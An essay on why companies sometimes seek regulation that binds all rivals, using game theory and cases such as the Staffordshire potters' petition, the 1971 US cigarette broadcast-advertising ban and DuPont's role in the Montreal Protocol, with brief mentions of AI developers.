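# How Public Pressure, Regulation and Industry Pledges Free Companies from Competitive Constraints

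## Why a company might want to be forced

Companies usually oppose rules that raise their costs, but sometimes a company asks for one. The standard explanation is that its managers want to adopt a costly practice, such as a safer product or a slower pace of development, but cannot do it alone because rivals who refuse would take their customers. A law that binds every competitor removes this obstacle, and a public campaign or an industry-wide pledge may do the same. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Historians and campaigners have applied the explanation to cigarette makers, chemical manufacturers and egg producers, and companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have recently applied it to themselves. The explanation is sometimes false, because a company may instead welcome a rule that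 it expects to hurt a competitor more, that keeps a harsher rule away, or that it simply wants to be seen supporting.

### The potters' petition

In the early 1860s about 11,000 children and young people worked in the Staffordshire potteries, 4,500 of them aged between eight and twelve. H. A. Bruce, the minister in charge of a bill to protect them, gave the House of Commons these figures in 1864 (Hansard, *Bill 55 Second Reading*). Some of the children turned a potter's wheel all day, and others carried wet clay on moulds into a drying room heated to 120 degrees or more. They worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and thirteen or fourteen under the worst.

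Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, had sent the government a memorial, or formal petition, deploring the evils of their trade. They wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers, and concluded that "some legislative enactment is wanted". Marx quoted the memorial in a footnote to *Capital Volume One*, but his extract leaves out why an agreement would fail. Bruce explained that only some employers would ever consent to one.

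Marx dated the petition to the beginning of 1863, but it is probably older. By Bruce's account, the firms also asked for a commission of inquiry, and Parliament appointed one in 1862, according to a local-history page, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. The date matters a little because it helps show whether the firms acted before the government did. In June 1863 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that he had received the commission's first report two days before and had no present intention of proposing a bill, according to Hansard. The firms had therefore petitioned before the government planned to legislate. Bruce thought this was perhaps the first time that employers themselves had started a campaign to protect workers from excessive hours, and another member, Charles Adderley, described the existing Factory Act as "a protection of the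 good manufacturer against the bad".

Competition was only part of the firms' trouble. The boys worked for adult potters rather than for the firms, and many of these men idled through Monday and Tuesday, then kept the boys late for the rest of the week to make up the time. The magazine Once a Week, which described the petition in September 1863, explained that the firms could not control the men without the law's help. The men had also threatened to quit if steam engines replaced their children at the wheel. The commissioners whom Bruce quoted likewise said that manufacturers feared unrest and late orders if they tried to stop the practice themselves. A law would therefore have bound both the firms' rivals and their own workshops, and the petition does not show which mattered more to the signatories.

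### A banker and some hockey players

Nearly a century and a half later, Charles Prince gave a similar account. In July 2007, as chief executive of Citigroup, the largest American banking company, he had defended the bank's lending for corporate buyouts by saying that while the music played "you've got to get up and dance". In April 2010 he had to explain the remark to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crash. He said that Citigroup would have lost market share and key employees by pulling back, and that it would have been "impossible" to tell its bankers to sit out the boom and expect any of them to stay, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the finance blog Naked Capitalism in *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010). He had instead asked regulators to curb risk-taking across the whole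 industry.

The blogger wanted to see evidence of that request. Henry Paulson, Treasury Secretary in 2007, provides some in his memoir, *On the Brink*, where he recalls that Prince asked him that year whether officials could order the banks to take fewer risks. Both accounts date from 2010, when Prince had good reason to say he had asked, but Paulson had less reason to say so.

A company can sincerely want its industry restrained but focus on the wrong risk. Even if Prince meant every word, the rule he had in mind might not have saved the bank, because he was talking about buyout loans. He resigned in November 2007 over mortgage-backed securities, on which Citigroup expected to lose a further $8 billion to $11 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Citigroup CEO falls victim to loan crisis*. In testimony that HousingWire quotes, he told the inquiry that $40 billion of top-rated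 securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not "have excited my attention".

The best-known example of the problem comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which begins with a Newsweek story about Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player whose brain was injured by a blow from a stick. Few professionals wore helmets. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the others didn't. If the league forced them, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, declared that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he had not.

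Many hockey players went without helmets because they believed helmets slowed them down, which is an ordinary competitive disadvantage. Others feared ridicule, and the star Bobby Hull cited vanity. Schelling saw that a rule affects these concerns about image differently, because it changes what wearing a helmet means. A man who chooses a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. According to a column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favoured a helmet rule when they could vote in secret. A secret ballot is about the best evidence available of a private preference, meaning what a party would choose if all its rivals had to choose the same.

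### Two firms and a penalty

An example with invented numbers shows what the potters, the banker and the players had in common. Two firms sell the same product. Each can be careful and test the product properly, or be fast and sell it sooner. The table gives each firm's profit, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

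If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Either way, A gains 1 by being fast, and the same is true for B. So both are fast and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated.

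If the two managers meet beforehand and promise each other to be careful, the payoffs in the table don't change. A manager who believes the other's promise can earn 4 by breaking her own, and one who doesn't believe it should go fast to avoid ending up with 1. The promise, like Awrey's vow, is cheap talk, a statement that people can make and break without penalty.

Suppose somebody now imposes a penalty of *f* on any firm that goes fast. Going fast then earns 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 2 − *f* against a fast one, while taking care still earns 3 and 1. Care is therefore the better choice in both cases if *f* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, going fast earns only 2.5 or 0.5, so both firms take care. Each earns 3, and neither ever pays the penalty. Since each earned 2 without it, both would vote to be forced to take care.

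The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 3 in the top left corner. If mutual care were worth only 1.5 to each firm, both would prefer the race and vote against the penalty. An outsider cannot learn this payoff from a press release, and a firm that dislikes a practice can always claim it would gladly adopt it if its rivals did.

### When a promise can be enough

The game changes if a firm that goes fast alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers have begun to notice which products fail. Against a careful rival, a firm now earns 3 by taking care and only 2.5 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it still earns 2 by going fast and 1 by taking care. Each firm therefore wants to do what the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will.

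If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, care earns A an average of 1 + 2*p* and speed earns 2 + 0.5*p*, so care is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will be careful, both will go fast, though neither wants to. A promise may help here by raising each firm's confidence above two-thirds. Schelling made the same distinction for groups of any size. In some situations, the better outcome lasts once everyone expects it, and communication may be enough to bring it about. In others, including the prisoner's dilemma, people need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each party's choice conditional on everyone else's.

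Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Schelling, objected to relying on talk even in the easier case. A firm that has already decided to go fast earns 2.5 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is fast, so it will promise to be careful in order to get its rival to be careful. A firm that means to keep its word makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

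In a 1996 survey of the theory of cheap talk, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged the force of this argument but still expected talk to help. In our example, their reasoning is that a firm whose promise is believed does best by keeping it, since it earns 3 for care and 2.5 for cheating. The bluffer in Aumann's story successfully deceives its rival but earns half a point less than if it had kept its promise. Only a firm that doubts it will be believed has a reason to plan on speed. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes belief depend on the firm's record rather than its words, and a firm with a history of broken promises may find that its next one changes nobody's estimate of *p*. Their reasoning also doesn't apply to the first table, where a firm that has been believed earns 4 by cheating.

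Much therefore depends on which game an industry is in, and the firms' own descriptions do not settle it. The claim "We would do it if the others did" is true in the assurance game but false in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm acting freely would go fast even if every rival took care. Such a firm wants a rule that binds it along with its rivals. If members start cheating after everybody has signed, while the others are still keeping their word, that suggests the payoff from cheating was closer to 4 than to 2.5.

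### Campaigns, laws and pledges

The penalty in the example could come from a law, enforced through inspectors and fines. The law would apply to every firm in the country, including those that never wanted to be careful, but not to firms abroad unless it also covered imports.

Campaigns penalize going fast through boycotts and embarrassment, usually aimed at well-known companies. Suppose a campaign lowers only Firm A's payoff from going fast by 1.5. A now does better by being careful, whatever Firm B does. B goes fast and earns 4, while A earns 1, down from 2 before the campaign. A then has a new reason to want a law, or at least to direct the campaigners towards B.

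A joint pledge imposes no penalty by itself. In the assurance game it can serve as a coordination device, which is anything that lets parties expect the same behaviour of one another. In the prisoner's dilemma it also needs a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes a party for breaking its word. Each firm might deposit 1.5 with a third party and forfeit the money if it goes fast. The payoffs are then the same as under the fine. No firm would sign such a contract alone, because it would earn 1 while its rival earned 4, so the contract should take effect only when the rival has signed too. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to AI developers in 2019.

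Most industries have more than two firms, and they seldom all join a pact. Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain by restraining itself while everyone else carried on as before. He called this number *k*. The two-firm table can be extended to show it. Suppose a careful firm earns 1 plus twice the share of its rivals that are careful, and a fast firm earns 2 plus twice that share. With eleven firms, a pact of six leaves each member with exactly 2, the same as with no pact. A pact of seven gives each member 2.2, so *k* is 7. The four outsiders earn 3.4 each as free riders, benefiting from the pact without restraining themselves. The members may resent them, but they still do better than if the pact fell apart. On the same formula, if only 26 of 180 potteries had restrained themselves, they would have earned about 1.3 each, less than the 2 they would have earned with no pact.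 This treats all potteries as equals, which they were not, but it shows why the petitioners had no faith in an agreement that only some employers would join.

Whether outsiders ruin a pact depends on what the pact covers. Schelling contrasted whalers who ration their catch with whalers who pay for a lighthouse. If enough ships outside the ration hunt freely, restraint won't benefit the whalers who practice it, however many join, and each new member leaves more whales for those who stay out. Ships that use a lighthouse without paying don't make it less useful to the others, and each new contributor lowers the other contributors' share of the cost. In an assurance game, a large enough pact can bring in the rest, because its size makes joining the better choice for outsiders.

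The footnote in which Marx quoted the potters also describes a contrasting case. When the price of cotton rose, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand their own business at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money to support the campaign. Marx gives no source for this and was not a neutral observer of mill-owners. If his account is right, the voluntary agreement broke down between large and small firms, and the small firms that lost out came to favor regulation.

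### Other reasons to welcome a rule

The Blackburn employers may have wanted shorter hours for everyone, but they may also have wanted to weaken their larger competitors. Economists call the second motive raising rivals' costs, a name Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave it in 1983. A firm with this motive supports a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more, and it may not care about the required practice itself. Suppose a rule costs a large firm 0.2 and a small firm 1, and the small firm cuts back, so the large one picks up sales worth 0.5. The large firm comes out 0.3 ahead, even if the rule makes no one safer.

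The potters' petition can be read this way. Once a Week described the 26 signatories as principal firms of the district, and reported that smaller manufacturers said they could not afford the machinery that would replace the boys. A limit on child labour would therefore have hurt the small firms more. But the larger firms also depended on the children, and had their own excuse for not installing steam, which was that their workrooms were badly laid out for it. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, since nothing in the magazine or the 1864 debate suggests that the signatories expected their small neighbours to close.

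A firm may also accept a mild rule to forestall a strict one. If managers see a 60 per cent chance of a law that would cost them 1.5, they face an expected loss of 0.9, so they would do better to accept a gentler rule costing 0.5 if it prevents the stricter law. This motive usually shows in arguments over the text, such as the potters' dispute over Bruce's bill. The bill allowed children to work from the age of eight under the half-time system, which split their days between work and school. The manufacturers wanted no children under ten at all, and above that age they wanted the rules that already applied to mines, where a boy of ten or eleven could work if a schoolmaster certified that he could read and write. They were asking for a stricter age limit than the government proposed, but a much weaker schooling requirement. A school inspector had called the education clauses of the mines law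 "a complete failure" in the mining districts of Staffordshire and Shropshire, and others reported schoolmasters certifying boys who could barely read. However, one manufacturer in the Commons, Alderman Copeland, also proposed a limit of seven and a half hours a day for children over ten, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the law weak.

A firm may also call for regulation to improve its reputation. When no bill is in sight, the call carries little risk and may please customers, staff or the newspapers, so it is weak evidence that the firm wants to be regulated. The firm's position becomes more informative when a particular bill appears and it has to decide what to tell legislators about the clauses that would cost it money.

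A firm can have all of these motives at once and also sincerely want the practice. It is more useful to ask about things that leave evidence than to ask which motive was the real one, because that question can rarely be answered. Four questions, each tied to a part of the example, cover most of what is needed to judge a case.

1. **Did the firm want the practice before the pressure came?** This tests whether mutual care was really worth 3 to it. Earlier behaviour, internal documents and secret votes count for more than later recollection.
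2. **Were rivals bound too?** If they were not, the careful firm was earning 1 while somebody else earned 4, and the arrangement was unlikely to last.
3. **Was a breach visible and costly?** The penalty has to exceed 1 after allowing for the chance of escaping it. A fine of 2 that falls on one breach in three has an expected cost of about 0.67, and under the first table both firms would still go fast.
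4. **Did the public gain?** The table contains only the firms' profits. Two firms that agree to keep prices high face the same payoffs as two that agree to be careful, which is one reason competition law looks hard at agreements between rivals. Schelling pointed out that the people organising themselves out of a dilemma may be racketeers, bigots or monopolists.

The potters do fairly well on the first question, given the date of their petition, and well on the second, because the bill covered every pottery, willing or not. It passed in 1864, and *Key dates in the Sociological history and development of Great Britain* lists it as the Factory Acts (Extension) Act. On the third question, some members had warned that so many scattered workshops would be hard to police. Bruce answered that inspectors had managed in the cotton and woollen districts, where the mills were just as scattered.

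For the fourth, he relied on a comparison between towns. In Halifax, Bradford and Rochdale, where the Factory Acts already applied, 17 per cent of the children at grant-aided schools were over ten, against 7.89 per cent in the pottery district. The towns differed in other ways, and a member complained that the government's educational statistics for the potteries were unreliable. The evidence of harm was firmer. Among men between 45 and 55, chest disease killed 1,309 in every 100,000 at Stoke-upon-Trent, against 692 in England and Wales as a whole. The bill required workshops to be cleaned and ventilated, since shorter hours for children would not have removed the dust. A firm that did this on its own would have paid for something its neighbours did not.

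## The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, 1964 to 1971

Congress banned cigarette commercials from American television and radio starting in January 1971. Eighteen months before the ban took effect, the cigarette companies had offered to withdraw the commercials, provided they could all do so together without breaking competition law. The ban bound every company at once, like the rule the Staffordshire potters had wanted, but it is much less clear that it helped smokers.

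### A code and a letter

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Within weeks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed that every cigarette advertisement carry a health warning. In 1965 Congress instead passed a law that required a warning on packets and stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until July 1969.

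The companies had meanwhile adopted a voluntary code, which ended celebrity endorsements and promotions on college campuses. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), by the economist John Calfee, calls the code highly successful, and it may have been on those points, but it did not keep children from seeing cigarette commercials. People under 18 accounted for about 23% of all viewings of television cigarette commercials, according to FTC figures that the broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cited in *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969). Teenagers' exposure had risen by nearly 10% in a year, and younger children's by more than 13%.

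The companies also disagreed about advertising tar levels. Until 1966 the FTC did not allow them to advertise how much tar and nicotine their cigarettes contained. When it reversed this policy, the industry's self-regulation group objected, but two of the smaller companies left the group and tar advertising resumed. Small companies had more to gain from such claims because most of the smokers the claims might alarm were buying other companies' cigarettes.

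Much greater pressure began in December 1966, when John Banzhaf, a lawyer at a Manhattan firm that had Philip Morris as a client, wrote to the television station WCBS to ask for free airtime to answer its cigarette commercials. He relied on the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations that aired one side of a controversial public issue to air the other side too. WCBS replied that it had already covered the health question, so Banzhaf complained to the FCC. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. Banzhaf wanted equal time, but the FCC left the amount to each station's judgment. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968).

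From 1968 to 1970, one anti-smoking message aired for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. "All it took was a letter," Banzhaf told *Time*, whose *Cigarettes and Society* (1969) valued the free airtime at $75 million.

### The companies offer to leave

In February 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials. The restrictions in the 1965 law would lapse on July 1, and the FCC could then go ahead unless Congress renewed them. The FTC was also preparing to require warnings in all cigarette advertisements.

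On July 22 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American manufacturers were offering to stop advertising on television and radio at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case, when their contracts ran out. The manufacturers wanted protection from the antitrust laws because they feared that broadcasters would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages, according to Time's *Tobacco* (1969). The broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, had proposed phasing out the commercials over three years and were determined to fight the antitrust exemption.

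The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which President Nixon signed in April 1970, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio after January 1, 1971, so companies did not have to agree with their competitors to stop. No company could have broken the ban in secret, because commercials only work if people see them. The Act also delayed the FTC's action on warnings and stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly.

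Six radio companies challenged the ban in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost (*Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, 1971). One of the three judges, J. Skelly Wright, dissented. He thought the ban violated free speech and called the Act "a dramatic legislative coup for the tobacco industry".

### Why no company could stop alone

Six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes, and they had little room to cut prices, so they competed through advertising. They made about one and a half cents a packet, so a one-cent price cut would have cost them two-thirds of their profit, according to the political scientist Gideon Doron in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979). If a commercial mainly persuades Winston smokers to try Marlboro, one company gains the sales that the other loses. When both advertise heavily, they may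 spend a lot and end up with much the same customers, but a company that stops alone loses sales. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the two-firm table, with advertising in place of speed.

The free anti-smoking messages made the contest more destructive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one of six equal-sized companies runs four commercials, which win it 3 units of sales from its rivals. The commercials also trigger one anti-smoking message, which reduces the whole industry's sales by 6. The company bears only a sixth of that loss, so it comes out 2 ahead, while its rivals lose a total of 8. If all six companies do the same, the sales they take from one another cancel out and each loses 6 to the anti-smoking messages, before paying for any airtime. Wright described companies in the same position, afraid to stop advertising although each dollar they spent put more anti-smoking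 messages on the air.

All this assumes that commercials mostly moved smokers between brands. Frank Saunders, a Philip Morris executive, said in 1971 that television advertising "was never designed to create new smokers", but companies accused of recruiting children had a strong reason to say so. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) offers better support. It used a supply and demand model and found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but did stimulate competition before 1971. The FCC argued the opposite in 1969, saying nobody could seriously believe that the companies spent millions every year to no significant purpose. The spending is weak evidence, though, because companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also spend millions, even if the total number of smokers never changed.

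The industry had been through a similar contest in the 1950s. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, the four smaller companies played on smokers' fears in their advertising, while the two largest did not. Sales per person fell by 3% in 1953 and by another 6% in 1954. Calfee's *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985) explains that a company advertising this way bears only part of the cost of scaring people off cigarettes. It argues that companies' joint efforts to prevent such advertising rarely last without government support. The FTC provided that support by issuing guides that ruled out health claims, and sales recovered strongly in 1955. The FTC meant to protect smokers from unproven claims, but its guides also ended advertising that kept reminding them that cigarettes might be dangerous.

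### What the companies saved

The 1971 ban initially saved the companies money. Doron reported that they spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that spending remained well below its 1964–71 average for the next five years. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, also found a sharp initial fall, but with spending recovering and passing its old level within five years. Qi used once-confidential data that tobacco lawsuits had made public, which is a reason to prefer Qi's account. If it is right, the ban ended competition in broadcast advertising, and the companies gradually resumed competing by other means. In Qi's model, 74% of the later increase comes from the way competition among the companies developed over time, and 26% from learning.

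Researchers also disagree about profits. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indirect measures of competition before and after the ban. He concluded that competition had weakened and found that the industry's profits rose. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) reached a similar conclusion from an event study, which measures unusual movements in share prices when news about a regulation arrives. But Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no such benefit when he examined share prices again, and neither did Johnson and colleagues (1991).

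Event studies work poorly when investors see a regulation coming. In 1968 the brokerage Smith Barney told clients that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies, Liggett & Myers and Lorillard. Investors who believed this could have bought the shares long before Congress voted, leaving little price change around the vote for a later researcher to detect.

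*The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* uses annual data from 1963 to 2002 to estimate the lowest cost at which the industry could have sold the same number of cigarettes by changing its mix of labour, materials, machinery and advertising. Before the ban, about 70% of the industry's advertising was on television and radio, but the cheapest mix included no broadcast advertising. The average gap between actual and lowest possible costs shrank by about 48% after the ban. This result and an earlier finding by Farr, Tremblay and Tremblay (2001) that broadcast advertising mostly took customers from rivals both fit the prisoner's dilemma well. However, the calculation leaves out the anti-smoking messages. If their disappearance helped sales, some of the apparent gain in efficiency came from silencing critics rather than from cutting wasteful advertising.

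The ban may also have protected the established companies from newcomers. According to Mother Jones, Cullman saw this advantage in 1969, because launching a new brand without television would be prohibitively expensive. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more loyal to their brands after the ban. But new kinds of cigarette could still succeed. Low-tar brands, advertised heavily in print, grew from less than 1% of the market in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976. The ban probably hindered new companies more than new brands. Six companies already held almost the whole market, so new companies had offered little competition even before the ban.

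### Smoking after the ban

Stations had to air anti-smoking messages only because they aired cigarette commercials. Once the commercials stopped, campaigners had to buy airtime or persuade stations to donate it, and most of their messages disappeared.

Wright blamed this for a revival in smoking. Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 528.9 billion in 1969 and 536.4 billion in 1970, and the Department of Agriculture projected 546 billion for 1971. However, Wright dated the end of the commercials to January 1, 1970, a year too early, so nearly half of the recovery he described happened while both the commercials and the replies were still on television.

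Doron made a stronger case, though his comparison exaggerates the change. He reported that smoking per person fell by 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, while total sales rose by 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. But population growth raises total sales even if nobody smokes more. Wright's figures show total consumption falling by about 0.8% a year between 1967 and 1970. Comparing totals with totals gives a swing of more than three percentage points a year, rather than the five that Doron's figures suggest.

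Economists came to different conclusions about the ban's effect on smoking. Hamilton predicted in 1972 that the ban would increase smoking, and Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981) found that it had, but Baltagi and Levin (1986) disagreed. Smoking per person seems to have risen slightly after the ban before resuming a long decline. The ban's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed in those years, but there is little sign of the fall in smoking that its supporters expected.

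The anti-smoking messages may well have reduced smoking more than the commercials increased it. Doron's averages imply that smoking per person fell by about 0.9% a year from 1964 to 1967, before the messages became common, and almost three times as fast once they were on the air. Later research also provides some evidence that this kind of publicity works. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) estimated in *Tobacco Advertising* that $1.5 billion of public education over five years could reduce American tobacco use by about 2%, while a ban on outdoor advertising would probably change little.

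The ban could therefore free the companies from an expensive contest without making anyone healthier, because removing commercials that only move smokers between brands gives nobody a reason to quit. The public gained only if the commercials had recruited more smokers than the anti-smoking messages put off. Congress could have avoided this trade-off by banning the commercials and keeping the messages. In 1969 Paul Rand Dixon, the FTC's chairman, suggested that broadcasters keep giving the messages free airtime, but the Act did not require it.

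### The industry's second choice

Cullman's offer sounds like the potters' petition, but the companies had shown little interest in such a rule before they came under pressure. Eight manufacturers went to court to overturn the free-airtime ruling. Earlier in 1969 the industry lobbied Congress to extend the 1965 law, which would have kept the commercials on the air and stopped regulators from intervening. Time reported that an extension was the best the companies could hope for, and that leading senators planned to let the law's restrictions on regulators lapse. Cullman made his offer three weeks after those restrictions lapsed.

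The companies' first choice was apparently to keep advertising without interference. Their second was to leave the air together, which was much better for them than an FCC ban combined with FTC warnings in their remaining advertisements. The free-airtime ruling had also made joint withdrawal more attractive by giving each company a reason to want its rivals' commercials off the air. The companies seem to have been quite comfortable with the result. They had rejected the broadcasters' proposal for a gradual withdrawal as too slow, and when the ban reached the courts, they left the broadcasters to fight it.

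The request for antitrust protection came up again in the late 1990s, when the companies were negotiating a national settlement over the harm from smoking. Robert Pitofsky, then FTC chairman, supported limits on marketing tobacco to minors but objected to letting the companies agree on them among themselves, as the FTC reported at the time. He argued that Congress could impose the limits on each company by law, as it had in 1970. If the courts struck down such a law on free-speech grounds, a private agreement might become necessary, but until then the commission considered the call for immunity "premature", according to a separate FTC news release. The risk of such a ruling had grown since 1970 because the Supreme Court began to give advertising more free-speech protection in the mid-1970s, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* explains.

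Pitofsky's argument is also relevant to AI labs that want permission to slow down together. A law at least lets legislators, rather than the competitors, set the terms. But legislators may not set good terms. In the 1970 Act, Congress protected cigarette companies from stricter state rules.

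## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic chemicals. Engineers at General Motors found in the 1920s that they worked well in refrigerators, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, make the bubbles in insulating foam and clean electronic parts. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade, asked for a worldwide limit in 1986, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Like the cigarette companies, DuPont came to support a common rule after years of resistance, but this time the public clearly gained.

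### A promise with a condition

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were stable. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

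DuPont officials promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont set no threshold and named no outside judge, so it could decide for itself whether the research was credible. DuPont and other companies spent $3 million to $5 million studying the theory, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. According to the environmental group Greenpeace, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in July 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

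In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and other large consumer companies followed. American demand for aerosol sprays had fallen by more than half before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments refused to impose a similar ban.

Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of this. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so most of the loss probably came from demand disappearing at home rather than customers switching to European suppliers. The loss still left the American companies with too many plants, and for more than ten years they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

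When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the rules beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The lobby hardly had to campaign, because the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

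### Cheap CFCs and expensive substitutes

DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest cost too much. The producers later expected to charge five to ten times as much for substitutes as for the two most common CFCs.

A hypothetical example shows why manufacturers would not buy CFC substitutes. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, and a substitute would cost $8. A family would barely notice the extra $7, but the manufacturer who pays it gets nothing in return, because the refrigerator cools no better and the benefit to the ozone layer is spread over the whole world. The manufacturer may also have to redesign the compressor. As long as CFCs are legal, it will buy them, from somebody else if DuPont refuses to sell. DuPont therefore has no reason to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant to make the substitute.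 Once a rule removes CFCs from the market, every manufacturer has to pay the $7 and none loses sales to a cheaper rival.

Such a rule could also make DuPont richer. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, which would put DuPont's sales at roughly $250 million. The margins were thin. Substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and selling half the volume at six times the price would triple revenue. Small producers, especially in poor countries, could not make the substitutes and would lose their business, so the rule would also raise rivals' costs.

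In September 1986, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" to bring substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals into use. It estimated that with those incentives it could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years.

### The worldwide limit

The same statement called for a limit on CFC emissions worldwide. British scientists had reported the year before that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring, and the image of a hole in the sky alarmed the public more than a forecast of gradual loss had. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. In early 1987 senators introduced bills to end American production over six to eight years and to bar imports from countries that had not begun to do the same (European Stars and Stripes, 1987).

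The United States could plausibly threaten to act alone because it would have gained by doing so. The EPA and the President's Council of Economic Advisers both concluded that ozone loss would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein argues that the country therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, since cutting CFCs was worth the cost whatever other governments did. For American producers, however, a purely American law would have closed their home market for CFCs while leaving foreign companies free to sell them elsewhere, as the aerosol ban had done. DuPont therefore needed a treaty more than the US government did.

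European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes, and would accept only a limit that left room for growth. DuPont wanted assurance that the treaty would give the Europeans no advantage. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, addressed these concerns by limiting both what each country produced and what it consumed. Industrial countries agreed to cut both by half from 1986 levels by 1998, and developing countries got ten more years.

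### The cost of staying out

The Protocol restricted trade with non-members to discourage companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the treaty. From January 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and for a possible ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

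The economist Scott Barrett considers these restrictions the main reason countries joined. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he explains that cutting CFCs may still be a prisoner's dilemma for countries, but that trade sanctions make joining the treaty resemble an assurance game.

Suppose joining the treaty costs a country 3, because it has to buy more expensive chemicals, and staying out costs it 5 multiplied by the share of its export market inside the treaty. If half its export market is inside, staying out costs only 2.5, so it doesn't join. If 80% is inside, staying out costs 4, so it joins. The country is better off joining once the share passes 60%, and each country that joins raises the share for the others.

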